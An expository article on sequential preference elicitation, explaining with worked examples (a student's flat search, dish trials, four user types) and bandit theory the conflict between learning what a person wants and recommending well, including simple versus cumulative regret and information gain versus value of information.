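# Learning preferences and recommending well: when the two aims conflict in sequential preference elicitation

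## How an agent learns what someone wants before advising them

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in order to recommend something to them or act on their behalf. Film sites, shopping tools, medical decision aids and AI assistants all do it. It is sequential when the agent, the program giving the advice, chooses each question based on earlier answers. The agent has two aims, to learn about the person and to recommend well. Learning usually improves the recommendation. But questions take time and patience, so the agent has to choose among them, and the question that reveals the most about the person may do little to improve the recommendation.

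The idea of valuing information by how much it improves a decision comes from Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966). "Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation" (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to questions about a person's own preferences. "A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems" (Boutilier, 2002) treated the whole interview as one POMDP, a standard model for planning under uncertainty.

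### A flat search, step by step

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, describe a student choosing among seven flats that differ in rent, type, distance from the university and furnishing. At first she says only that she wants a low rent. She would also like an unfurnished flat near the university, but she has not mentioned either preference.

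A utility function gives each option a number for how good it is for this person. Suppose that the student's looks like this, in Swiss francs a month:

utility = 1,000 − rent − *c* × minutes of travel + *g* if the flat is unfurnished

The 1,000 is the same for every flat, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The agent can look up rents and distances, but it does not know *c*, what a minute of travel costs her, or *g*, what an unfurnished flat is worth to her. Suppose experience with other students suggests that *c* is 5 francs with probability 0.7 and 25 francs with probability 0.3, and that *g* is equally likely to be 0 or 50 francs, whatever *c* is. There are then four possible utility functions, and the agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each.

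The expected utility of a flat is its utility averaged over the belief. The table lists the expected utility of all seven flats. For each unfurnished flat, this includes 25 francs, the average of 0 and 50.

| Flat | Rent | Type | Minutes | Furnished | Utility if *c* = 5 | Utility if *c* = 25 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes | 515 | 175 | 413 |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes | 340 | −300 | 148 |
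| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no | 355 | 75 | 271 |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no | 400 | 300 | 370 |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no | 215 | −425 | 23 |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes | 290 | 250 | 278 |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no | 190 | 50 | 148 |

If the agent had to advise her now, it would recommend flat 1. If a minute costs her 5 francs, flat 1 is her best option and she loses nothing. If a minute costs her 25 francs, flat 4 is better by 125 francs a month on average. The expected loss is the shortfall from the person's true best option, averaged over the agent's belief. The agent gives the 25-franc case a probability of 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 125 = 37.5 francs a month.

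So the agent first asks the student whether she prefers flat 1 or flat 4. A student with the lower travel cost prefers flat 1 whatever she thinks about furniture, and a student with the higher one prefers flat 4. If she answers "flat 4" and her answer is reliable, the agent recommends flat 4 and the expected loss falls to zero, even though the agent still hasn't learned whether she cares about furniture.

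But people make mistakes, so suppose that one answer in ten does not match the person's true preference. The answer "flat 4" then has two possible explanations: a high travel cost and a correct answer (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or a low travel cost and a mistaken answer (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). By Bayes's rule, the probability of the high cost rises from 30% to 0.27/0.34, about 79%. Flat 4 now has the highest expected utility, at 321, against 258 for flat 6 and 245 for flat 1, and the expected loss from recommending it is about 24 francs. The agent can recommend flat 4 or ask another question.

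*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the general form of this loop. The agent starts with a belief about what the person wants. It asks a question, updates its belief on the answer, and repeats this until a stopping condition holds. It then recommends the best option under its current belief. The agent may set the stopping condition itself, or the person may end the conversation by taking one of the flats.

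The film recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) runs the same loop through chat. In a sample dialogue, the program asks a simulated user whether they want something more romantic than *My Best Friend's Wedding*, and the user asks for something less romantic. The program offers two films, but the user turns both down and asks for something less serious than *The Basketball Diaries*. The program then asks the user to choose between two comedies and suggests another pair of films, and the user accepts *How the Grinch Stole Christmas!* The program updates its belief about the user's preferences after every response, including the rejection, and makes a recommendation whenever the expected improvement from asking another question is too small.

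All this assumes that the person has a utility function to discover, which Viappiani and Boutilier call a methodological convenience. People find it hard to put numbers on what they want, and they often form preferences while they look. The student may never have thought about furniture until she saw an empty room, and if an agent had asked her about it in the abstract, she might have made up an answer on the spot. Viappiani and colleagues therefore built a search tool that shows real flats and lets the user object to them, without ever forcing her to answer about a preference she does not yet have.

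Chajewska and colleagues estimated the probabilities from preferences that earlier patients had stated. Without such data, the agent can keep a set of the utility functions that are still possible, without assigning them probabilities. For the student, *c* might lie anywhere from 5 to 25 and *g* anywhere from 0 to 50. Flat 4 costs 200 francs more than flat 1, saves 12 minutes and is unfurnished, so her choice of flat 4 implies that 12*c* + *g* is more than 200. The agent rules out every pair of values that doesn't meet this condition. If she doesn't care about furniture, for example, saving a minute must be worth more than 16.7 francs to her.

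If the agent has only a set of possible utility functions, without probabilities, it can't average over them, so it guards against the worst case, usually by keeping the largest possible loss (the maximum regret) small. Viappiani and Boutilier treat both approaches without favoring either. Using only a set requires no statistics and can give firm guarantees, but a mistaken answer may permanently rule out the student's true utility function. With probabilities, the same mistake only makes that function look less likely.

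### What the agent can ask

People find it relatively easy to compare two options because they don't have to produce a number. An agent can also ask them to choose from a shortlist of more than two. If the student picks one flat out of four, the agent learns that she likes it at least as much as each of the other three, so a single click provides three comparisons. She can also act on a shortlist, since she may rent the flat she picks.

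The agent can also ask about features, such as whether the student wants a cheaper place than this one, or whether she would prefer 30 square metres an hour away or 20 square metres five minutes away. Such questions cover many options at once, but they can mislead. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a tool that asks the student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference among these, but she wants an unfurnished place and guesses that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she says "apartment". The tool then steers her to flat 3 or flat 7 instead of the studio that suits her best.

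Gambles measure how strong a preference is. The interviewer assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then offers the person a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of the middling outcome is the *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two. Chajewska and colleagues quote a typical medical version, which asks whether a patient whose condition limits their activities would take a new pill that cures it with probability *p* and otherwise kills them painlessly. The traditional interview repeats the question with different values of *p* until the patient's answer changes, then starts again with the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead ask about one value of *p*, record whether the patient would take the gamble, and move to whichever outcome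 matters most next. This also spares patients questions close to their point of indifference, where their answers are least reliable.

A simpler approach is to ask people how much they expect to like something. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of members of the film site MovieLens, recommends this if the platform asks about the specific films it is choosing among.

### Why the agent need not learn everything

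An agent that knew a person's whole utility function could recommend the best option every time, but learning the whole function takes many questions. Chajewska and colleagues studied the decision of whether a pregnant woman should have a prenatal test, and which one. Five features, such as the type of test and whether she loses the pregnancy, combine into 108 outcomes. Removing the impossible and very unlikely ones still leaves more than 70. Asking her about a series of gambles for each outcome would take hours, and people tire and contradict themselves long before that.

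Simpler questions help only up to a point. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how people weigh six goals of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Their method needed about 40 comparisons per person (range 17 to 74) to estimate the six weights. Participants who gave up did so after 8.3 comparisons on average. On MovieLens, most requests for a guess went unanswered, and *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) warns that too many questions can make the answers worse. A long interview may therefore irritate the user and give the agent worse information per question.

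The agent can usually do without most of this information. Boutilier points out that the utility of an outcome has no bearing on the choice if the outcome cannot happen in the case at hand, and that some other preferences affect the quality of the choice too little to be worth asking about. The flats illustrate another reason not to ask. Only flats 2 and 5 are 32 minutes away. Flat 1 is cheaper and nearer than flat 2 and otherwise the same, and flat 3 beats flat 5 in the same way. Anyone who likes low rents and short journeys will therefore have a better option than either 32-minute flat, so the agent has no reason to ask how much the student would dislike a journey that long.

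Learning the whole function is sometimes worthwhile. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted it because the allocation policies open to the transplant system may change, and weights learned once can score policies that nobody has designed yet. The student, who is choosing one of seven flats this month, doesn't need to score future options.

### Two conflicts

Learning a lot about a person can conflict with learning what is needed to advise her. Starting from the same belief as before, the agent could instead ask whether an unfurnished flat is worth 50 francs a month to her or nothing. The agent began with even odds on this and seven to three on travel, so a reliable answer about furniture removes more uncertainty than one about travel. But flat 1 remains the best recommendation whichever answer she gives. The expected loss is 30 francs if she says "nothing" and 45 if she says "50", which averages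 to 37.5, the same as before the question. Asking her to compare flats 1 and 4 would have reduced the expected loss to zero.

Furniture could still have mattered. If the agent had thought that an unfurnished flat might be worth 100 francs to her, a "yes" would have raised flat 4's expected utility to 445, above flat 1's 413, and changed the advice. Whether a preference matters depends on the options available and on what else the agent does not know, so the agent cannot rely on a fixed list of important questions.

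Many methods nonetheless choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object that current language-model assistants commonly ask questions until their uncertainty about the user's intent falls below a threshold. This rule ignores how much an answer will improve the result and the burden on the user of giving it.

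A separate conflict arises when the agent learns by showing options, because the best options to show now may not be the ones it would learn the most from. Suppose the screen has room for two flats and the agent knows only that the student wants a low rent. The two cheapest are flats 1 and 2. Nearly anyone would pick flat 1, so the agent will learn almost nothing when she does. Flat 4 costs 100 francs more than flat 2, so it looks worse on the only preference she has stated. But if the agent shows it instead of flat 2 and she picks it, the agent learns that something other than rent matters to her.

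Viappiani and colleagues turn this into a rule that the agent should suggest options that are not the best given what the user has said so far, but would probably become the best if she stated one more preference. In their example, a shopper asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The closest matches all weigh about three kilograms, so she may never realise that lighter laptops are available and never say that weight matters.

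When an agent shows options chosen to learn what a person wants, the person may stop there. If they close the page after two minutes, those options were the agent's final advice, and the safest options would have been better for them. Viappiani and Boutilier describe this tension as the need for a set of options that is both good to choose from and informative as a question. They prove that under certain conditions the same set is best for both.

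## Deciding which recommendations count

Whether an agent should risk a poor suggestion in order to learn something depends on which of its suggestions matter to the person. Suppose it shows option *x*ₜ in round *t* and, after *n* rounds, gives a final recommendation *y*. One formula covers most cases:

total value = *w*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ) + *W* *u*(*y*) − cost of asking

Here *u* is the person's utility function, each *w* is the importance of an option shown along the way, and *W* is the importance of the final recommendation. The agent doesn't know *u*, so it maximises the expected total given its beliefs about *u*. A question put in words, such as whether the student wants a furnished flat, shows her no option, so it adds only to the cost.

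Suppose an agent picks dishes for a customer. It knows that she rates lentil soup 6 out of 10. She has never tried the fish curry, and the agent thinks she would rate it 9 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, which averages 4.1. Serving the curry once would reveal her rating. If the agent does this and then recommends whichever dish she likes better, that recommendation is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.9 on average. Without the trial, it would recommend the soup, which is worth 6.

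If she is choosing a dish for her wedding, only the last recommendation counts, so every *w* is 0 and *W* is 1. The agent should serve the curry as long as the time and trouble of a tasting amount to less than 0.9 points for her.

If she eats each recommended dish for dinner, every recommendation counts equally. Serving curry tonight scores 1.9 points lower on average than serving soup, but knowing how much she likes it adds 0.9 points to each later dinner. Ignoring any burden of asking her, trying curry is worthwhile only if she has at least three more dinners to come.

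She may also stop at any round and accept the current recommendation. The weight of a round is then the probability that she stops there. If she stops after the first dish with probability *q*, starting with the curry is worth 4.1*q* + 6.9(1 − *q*) and starting with the soup is worth 6, so the agent should start with the curry only if *q* is below about 0.32. If she has the same chance of stopping after every round, the weights shrink from *q* to *q*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *q*)², and so on. At *q* = 0.2, the first five rounds have 67% of the total weight and the planned final recommendation has only 33%.

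This assumes that she can't go back. A student who has seen flat 1 can usually still rent it after the agent has shown her something worse, so a bad suggestion wastes little more than the time she spent viewing it. A designer therefore needs to know how often people leave early and whether they can still choose an earlier recommendation when they do.

### Simple and cumulative regret

The most precise results on this conflict come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent has *K* options, tries one per round and sees a noisy result. Option *i* has an unknown average result μᵢ, and the highest average is μ*. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) splits each round into two steps. The agent tries an option *I*ₜ, then names an option *J*ₜ to recommend if the trials end there. It needs a recommendation every round because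 a stopping signal may arrive after any of them.

Simple regret is the loss from the final recommendation alone:

*r*ₙ = μ* − μ(*J*ₙ)

Cumulative regret is the sum of the losses from everything tried along the way:

*R*ₙ = (μ* − μ(*I*₁)) + … + (μ* − μ(*I*ₙ))

Simple regret suits the wedding and cumulative regret suits the dinners. Simple regret, averaged over the agent's belief, is the expected loss from the flat search. Bubeck and colleagues' stopping signal doesn't quite fit the customer who may settle for the dish in front of her, because their agent can try one option while recommending another. If she can only take what she has just tasted, her loss is a cumulative regret that gives later rounds less weight.

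Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the two measures with clinical trials. When patients with a severe disease enter a trial, the test is also their treatment, so every wrong choice counts. A company comparing formulas for a skin cream cares about the one it will sell, and it hardly matters if some formulas work poorly on volunteers during the test.

One could instead measure how often the agent misses the best option. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, argue against this when samples are scarce, because that probability depends on the gap between the best option and the runner-up. If two flats are almost equally good for the student, an agent needs many answers to tell them apart. But she would lose almost nothing by renting the worse one, so the simple regret would be small.

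### Why low regret along the way slows the final choice

The two aims overlap. If an agent chooses its final recommendation at random, in proportion to how often it has tried each option, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by *n*. So an agent that does well along the way can always give decent final advice, but Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit on how good this advice can be.

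Their theorem concerns results with two outcomes, such as "liked" and "disliked". Suppose that, whatever the options' averages, the agent's expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function *e*(*n*). The constant may depend on the averages. Now take any set of at least three options whose averages all differ and are all below 1, and let Δ be the gap between the best and the second best. Then there is a constant *D*, and some order in which to present the options, for which

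expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−*D* *e*(*n*))

This holds no matter how the agent turns its observations into a recommendation. The theorem allows reordering the options because an agent that always recommends the first one listed would be right whenever the best option came first.

The proof uses the case where, by bad luck, the best and worst options both produce only dislikes. The agent then cannot tell them apart, because it would see the same feedback if their positions were swapped. Averaged over the two arrangements, it therefore picks the best option at most half the time, and any other choice loses at least Δ.

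It remains to show that such bad luck is likely enough to matter. If the best option has an average of 0.7, the chance that it fails *m* times in a row is 0.3 to the power *m*, so the probability of bad luck depends on how often the agent keeps trying an option that keeps failing. An agent with low cumulative regret can't try it often, because as far as the agent can tell, the option might be worthless, and every further trial would then add to the regret. Bubeck and colleagues use the cap on regret in that case to limit the expected number of trials to a constant times *e*(*n*). They treat the worst option in the same way. Multiplying the two probabilities by the half and by Δ gives the bound.

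The best achievable cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of *n*. With *e*(*n*) = ln *n*, the theorem's exp(−*D* *e*(*n*)) becomes *n*^(−*D*), so simple regret can fall only polynomially. An agent that ignores cumulative regret and tries every option equally often achieves far lower simple regret in the long run. If it recommends the option with the best observed average, its expected simple regret is at most the sum, over the inferior options, of Δᵢ exp(−Δᵢ² *n*/*K*), where Δᵢ is the gap between option *i* and the best and *n* is a multiple of *K*.

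With three options that average 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, this bound is about 0.0037 after 300 rounds and 0.00007 after 600. This doubling divides the bound by 55, and doubling again divides it by almost 3,000. If the regret fell like 1/*n*², every doubling would divide it by only four.

No method can do better than this exponential kind of decline, since cumulative regret can never exceed *n*. But Bubeck and colleagues show that an agent can shift its balance between the two aims. UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), a standard low-regret method, scores each option by its observed average plus a bonus for having few trials, then tries the option with the highest score. A parameter α sets the size of the bonus. Raising α makes the agent explore more, which raises the guaranteed upper bound on cumulative regret. If the agent then recommends the option it has tried most, the upper bound on its simple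 regret falls roughly like *n* to the power −2(α − 1), once *n* is large enough.

### When there are few rounds

The theorem is about the long run. Equal sampling spreads *n* rounds thinly over *K* options, while UCB soon concentrates on the promising ones, which are those still in doubt. With many options and a moderate number of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues find that UCB gives both a better final recommendation and lower cumulative regret. In their two simulations with 20 options, each averaged over 10,000 runs, the UCB-based methods did better at moderate *n*. Neither simulation showed the eventual advantage of equal sampling, because for large *n* the simple regret is usually too small to measure, sometimes below computer precision. At very small *n*, Bubeck and colleagues could say little in favour of either method.

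Most interviews about preferences have few rounds. The participants who gave up on the heart-transplant questions answered about eight comparisons on average, too few to cover 20 options even once. The theorem is therefore no reason to show a person options at random in a short conversation.

An agent judged only on its final choice can also explore more efficiently than by trying every option equally often. Zhao and colleagues study Sequential Halving, which tries all the surviving options equally, drops the worse half and repeats. With 64 options and 384 trials, it has six stages of 64 trials each. It tries all 64 options once, the best 32 twice, the best 16 four times, and so on, up to 32 times each for the last two. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, its worst-case simple regret with *K* options and *n* trials is about √(*K*/*n*), which is the best any method can guarantee.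 When there are fewer trials than options, they run the same procedure on random subsets of growing size. It can then return a good option without having tried them all, which a film site needs if its catalogue has far more films than a user is willing to try.

### The price of having both

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, quantify the conflict when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. They consider all problems with *K* options in which results lie between 0 and 1 and the best option leads by at least Δ. If an agent fails to identify the best option with probability at most exp(−φ)/4 in every such problem, its cumulative regret in the hardest of them must be at least φ(*K* − 1)/(8Δ).

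With ten options and a lead of 0.1, this comes to 11.25φ. An agent allowed to fail 1% of the time has φ = 3.2, so it incurs a regret of at least 36 in the hardest case. If it is allowed to fail only once in a million times, the minimum rises to 140. Each tenfold cut in the allowed failure rate adds about 26 to the minimum.

No agent can therefore be optimal for both aims. The lowest failure rates fall exponentially with the number of rounds, which requires φ to grow in proportion to *n*, and regret then grows at the same rate. If an agent keeps its regret logarithmic, φ can grow only logarithmically, so the failure rate falls polynomially. Bubeck and colleagues found the same conflict, and Zhong and colleagues also give explicit values for the constants in the earlier theorem.

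Zhong and colleagues' own algorithm has a single setting, γ, that shifts it between the two aims by raising or lowering the bonus for little-tried options. They tested it on simulated ratings for the 22 films with at least 50,000 ratings in a MovieLens dataset. It found the top film more than 99% of the time, with fewer rounds and less regret than a rival method that stops once it is confident enough. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't completely fair because the two methods have different stopping rules. The top film was the one with the highest average rating across all users, which needn't be the best film for any particular user.

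The picture looks kinder when the agent may choose when to stop experimenting. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, consider a large population that receives one treatment after another. At some point the experimenter stops and gives everyone else the treatment that looks best. The cost to minimise is

*c* × length of experiment + total regret

where total regret covers everyone, both during the experiment and after it, and *c* is the price of keeping the experiment going for one more person. This is the weighted objective again, with a weight of 1 on every person and *c* as the cost of asking.

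In one simulation, 100 million people receive one of six treatments with average benefits of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each observed benefit includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best method tested, top-two Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each treatment's average benefit. It draws one random value from each distribution and calls the treatment with the highest value the leader. It then repeats the draws until a different treatment has the highest value, and calls that one the challenger. The next person gets the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. Over 10,000 runs, top-two Thompson sampling led to much shorter experiments and much less regret than a method that usually gave the treatment with the best results so far and otherwise picked at random.

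As the experiment goes on, the leader is nearly always the truly best treatment, so β becomes the share of people who receive it. Qin and Russo's large-population formulas predict the following frontier for the six treatments.

| Share given the best treatment (β) | People in the experiment | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.446 | 4,150 | 622 |
| 0.7 | 5,520 | 487 |
| 0.9 | 14,250 | 437 |
| 0.99 | 135,500 | 422 |
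| approaching 1 | grows without limit | approaches 421 |

A regret of 1 is the loss from giving one person the worst treatment instead of the best. With 100 million people, lowering β from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the experiment to less than a ninth of its length and adds 15 to the regret. Lowering β further to 0.446 gives the shortest experiment and adds another 185 to the regret.

The saving comes from people who received the best treatment but taught the experimenter little. To tell two treatments apart, the experimenter needs enough observations of each. Once the best treatment has thousands, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from its less-tested rivals. Giving the best treatment to another person does that person no harm, but it hardly reduces the uncertainty. Lowering β from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the number of people who receive the best treatment during the experiment from about 134,000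 to about 12,800. At β = 0.9 the closest rival needs about 990 people, and it would need at least 921 however long the experiment ran.

Qin and Russo prove a general version of this. For any β of at least 1/3, some method keeps the experiment to at most 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible length and the regret to at most 1/β times the lowest possible. At β = 1/2, both are at most double their minimums.

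They also prove that β is the only thing that has to change when the costs do. The efficient way to divide the remaining trials among the rivals is to let the evidence against each one grow at the same rate, so a close rival gets many trials and a hopeless one gets few. At β = 0.9, the treatment with an average of 0.8 gets about 7% of the trials and the one with an average of 0 gets about 0.3%. This division depends on β but not directly on the costs. The costs then determine the best β:

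β = √(sum over the rivals of *p*ⱼ² (*c* + Δⱼ)/*c*)

where *p*ⱼ is rival *j*'s share of the trials and Δⱼ is how much worse it is than the best. When time is expensive, *c* is large and β approaches the value that finds the best treatment fastest. When time is nearly free, β approaches 1.

These results are compatible with the impossibility result that Zhong and colleagues proved. No point on Qin and Russo's frontier minimises both length and regret either, and reaching the lowest regret takes an experiment of unlimited relative length. But Qin and Russo's experimenter can tolerate a failure rate of about one divided by the population size, because the expected loss from a wrong choice is then tiny. At that failure rate, φ is logarithmic in the population size, and logarithmic regret is enough to achieve it. The conflict becomes severe when an agent wants its failure rate to fall exponentially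 with the number of rounds, which makes sense only if the final choice will affect far more people than the trials did.

### Learning from pairs

In a duelling bandit, the agent shows two options per round and sees which one the person picks. Researchers usually assume that one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. The other options may form cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

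*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) shows that a second slot eases the conflict, because the agent can keep its current favourite in one slot and test alternatives in the other. How much this helps depends on how regret is defined. Weak regret is zero whenever either slot holds the best option, so once the agent has found that option, it can keep testing with almost no regret. Under strong regret, every test adds regret because both slots must hold the best option for the round's regret to be zero.

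Their method first finds a likely winner through a series of knockout tournaments. For weak regret, it then compares this favourite with every other option and holds a new tournament among any that seem to beat it. Each pass requires stronger evidence, so mistakes quickly become rare. If no two options are exactly tied, the number of comparisons needed to find the winner grows in proportion to the number of options, and so does the total weak regret, however long the process runs. Strong regret also continues to grow with the logarithm of time. So when a person will take the better of two options, an agent can come close to achieving both aims, and the case for longer shortlists rests on a similar idea.

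Those guarantees still require many answers. Wang and Ding's test for a single pair repeats the comparison until the result is clear. If the agent accepts a 5% chance of error, the test needs at least 20 answers, even if they all agree. A website can collect those from 20 visitors, but nobody would ask one student the same question 20 times. If she had misunderstood it, her repeated answers would also all be wrong in the same way.

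*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) identifies a conflict that the extra slot doesn't remove. An agent can rule out an option by showing that any other option beats it, and the quickest comparison may not include the winner. Suppose flat 4 is the best flat for the student, but she picks it over flat 2 only 60% of the time because they differ in rent, distance, type and furnishing, which makes them hard to compare. Flat 1 is the same type as flat 2 but cheaper and nearer, so she picks it over flat 2 95% of the time. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead over 50%, which is 10 points for flat 4 and 45 points for flat 1. Ruling out flat 2 therefore takes about a twentieth as many answers with flat 1 as its opponent, but a screen showing flats 1 and 2 doesn't offer her flat 4,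 the one she should rent.

Finding such an opponent also takes comparisons. Saad and colleagues prove that this trade-off between searching for a decisive comparison and confirming its result is unavoidable, and give a method within logarithmic factors of the best possible. The conflict disappears if the winner is also every other option's strongest opponent. This holds when a person has a single utility function and answers more reliably as the difference in utility grows. It can fail when some pairs are easier to compare than others, as with the flats, or when the agent pools answers from people with different tastes.

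### What carries over to preference questions

The bandit theorems treat the options as unrelated, so an agent can learn about an option only by trying it. Preferences usually have more structure. The agent learned from the student's choice between flats 1 and 4 how much a minute of travel matters to her, and therefore how she would rank flats she had never seen. An agent that learns about shared features may need far fewer trials of poor options, and the exact rates in these theorems don't necessarily apply to it.

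The agent can also ask questions without offering anything. Comparing two imaginary flats takes the student some time but doesn't expose her to a bad recommendation, so an agent that asks such questions doesn't face the conflict between simple and cumulative regret. The conflict arises when the agent asks about real options that the user might take, as with the film recommender that offers pairs of films until the user accepts one.

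Qin and Russo warn that their results don't suit small populations or expensive experiments. A student choosing one flat is a very small population, since only one choice follows the last question. Stopping early with a decent flat may therefore be better than asking more questions to make sure of the best one. Their figures fit a music or meal service better, where each person makes hundreds of choices.

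## Choosing questions by what they teach or by what they improve

Even when only the final recommendation counts and every question takes the same time, the agent has to decide what to ask. It can score a question by how much it expects to learn from the answer, or by how much it expects the answer to improve its recommendation.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible values of an unknown quantity *Z* have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

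*H*(*Z*) = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely cases have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, where the sum covers every possible answer *r*:

information gain = *H*(*Z*) − Σ *P*(*r*) × *H*(*Z* after *r*)

Value of information is the expected improvement in the recommendation:

value of information = Σ *P*(*r*) × (highest expected utility after *r*) − (highest expected utility now)

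The sum in the second formula is the question value. The value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore an answer, and it is zero if the same option stays best whatever the person says. In the flat search, asking about furniture gains 1 bit of information but is worth nothing. Asking the student to compare flats 1 and 4 gains 0.88 bits and is worth 37.5 francs a month.

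The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed information gain in 1956 as a way to choose experiments. According to *Active Inference with People* (2026), he meant it for experiments whose goal is knowledge rather than a decision. Preference elicitation usually ends in a decision, but *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard criterion there too. A designer can switch between information gain and a criterion that measures how much a question improves the decision, without rebuilding the rest of the system. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), for example, presents both for the same recommender.

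### Four types of person

Suppose there are four equally likely types of person and two options.

| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.5 |

Without asking anything, the agent recommends B. Now let it ask one question, which the person answers truthfully.

The agent could ask, "Are you either type 1 or type 2?" Either answer leaves two possible types, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. After a "yes", the agent recommends A, which is worth 10. After a "no", A averages 5 and B averages 9, so it recommends B. The question value is the average of 10 and 9, which is 9.5.

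Or it could ask, "Are you type 4?" With probability 1/4 the answer is "yes", no uncertainty remains, and B is worth 10. Otherwise three types remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, and A is worth 10 to all of them. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question gains only 0.81 bits. But its question value is 10, the most any agent could achieve.

An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask "Are you type 1 or 2?" instead of "Are you type 4?" and lose half a point on average. It would end up less uncertain about the user's type but make worse recommendations. If the user answers "no", the agent can't tell type 3 from type 4, who want different things. It recommends B, and half the time the user is a type 3, who loses 2 points. A "no" to "Are you type 4?" would leave three possible types, but they all want A, so the agent wouldn't need to tell them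 apart.

The expected loss measures this harm. Asking a question doesn't change how good the person's true best option is, so the value of information equals the expected fall in this loss. The loss starts at 1.5. Asking about types 1 and 2 reduces it to 0.5, and asking about type 4 reduces it to zero.

Wrong answers reduce both measures but don't necessarily change which question ranks higher on each. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking about types 1 and 2 still gains more information (0.53 bits against 0.41), but asking about type 4 is still worth more (1.1 against 0.7).

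Harmless uncertainty also arises in engineering. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) study experiments that are run before a decision, such as choosing a drug dose that must stay within safe limits. They prove that if the limits depend on only some linear combinations of the unknown parameters, learning more about the rest leaves the expected loss from the decision unchanged, at least for small adjustments to the experiment. In their simulations of source location, epidemic control and drug dosing, many more experiments were nearly optimal for the decision than for information gain. If the same holds for questions, a designer can choose, from those that are nearly optimal for the decision, the one that people find easiest to answer.

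### What the information is about

The bits in the example measured information about the person's type, but *Z* can be anything unknown. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) lists a model's parameters, the best option, and later predictions as possible targets, and changing the target can reverse the choice of question.

Suppose the target is the best option, which is A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Its entropy is 0.81 bits. Asking about type 4 removes all of it, a gain of 0.81 bits. Asking about types 1 and 2 identifies the best option half the time and leaves A and B equally likely the other half, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.5 bits and the gain is 0.31 bits. With this target, information gain favors the same question as value of information.

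The target could also be the person's whole ranking of the options. With two options, the best option determines the ranking, so the example needs a third option, C, worth 9 to types 1 and 2, 7 to type 3 and 1 to type 4. C is nobody's favourite, and the agent wouldn't recommend it after any answer to either question. But types 1 and 2 prefer C to B, while types 3 and 4 prefer B. Asking whether the person is one of types 1 and 2 therefore reveals whether they rank C above B, so this question again gives more information about the target.

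| Question | Bits about the type | Bits about the ranking of A, B and C | Bits about the best option | Question value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you type 1 or 2?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 9.5 |
| "Are you type 4?" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 10 |

Several recent systems choose questions to learn about something close to their purpose. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers in order to steer a language model. It picks the survey question that should reveal the most about how the person would answer a set of target questions, even if another question would reveal more about the model's internal summary of the person. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes. It picks the comparison that should reveal the most about a treatment's average benefit to the patients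 of interest, judged by the clinicians' own standards.

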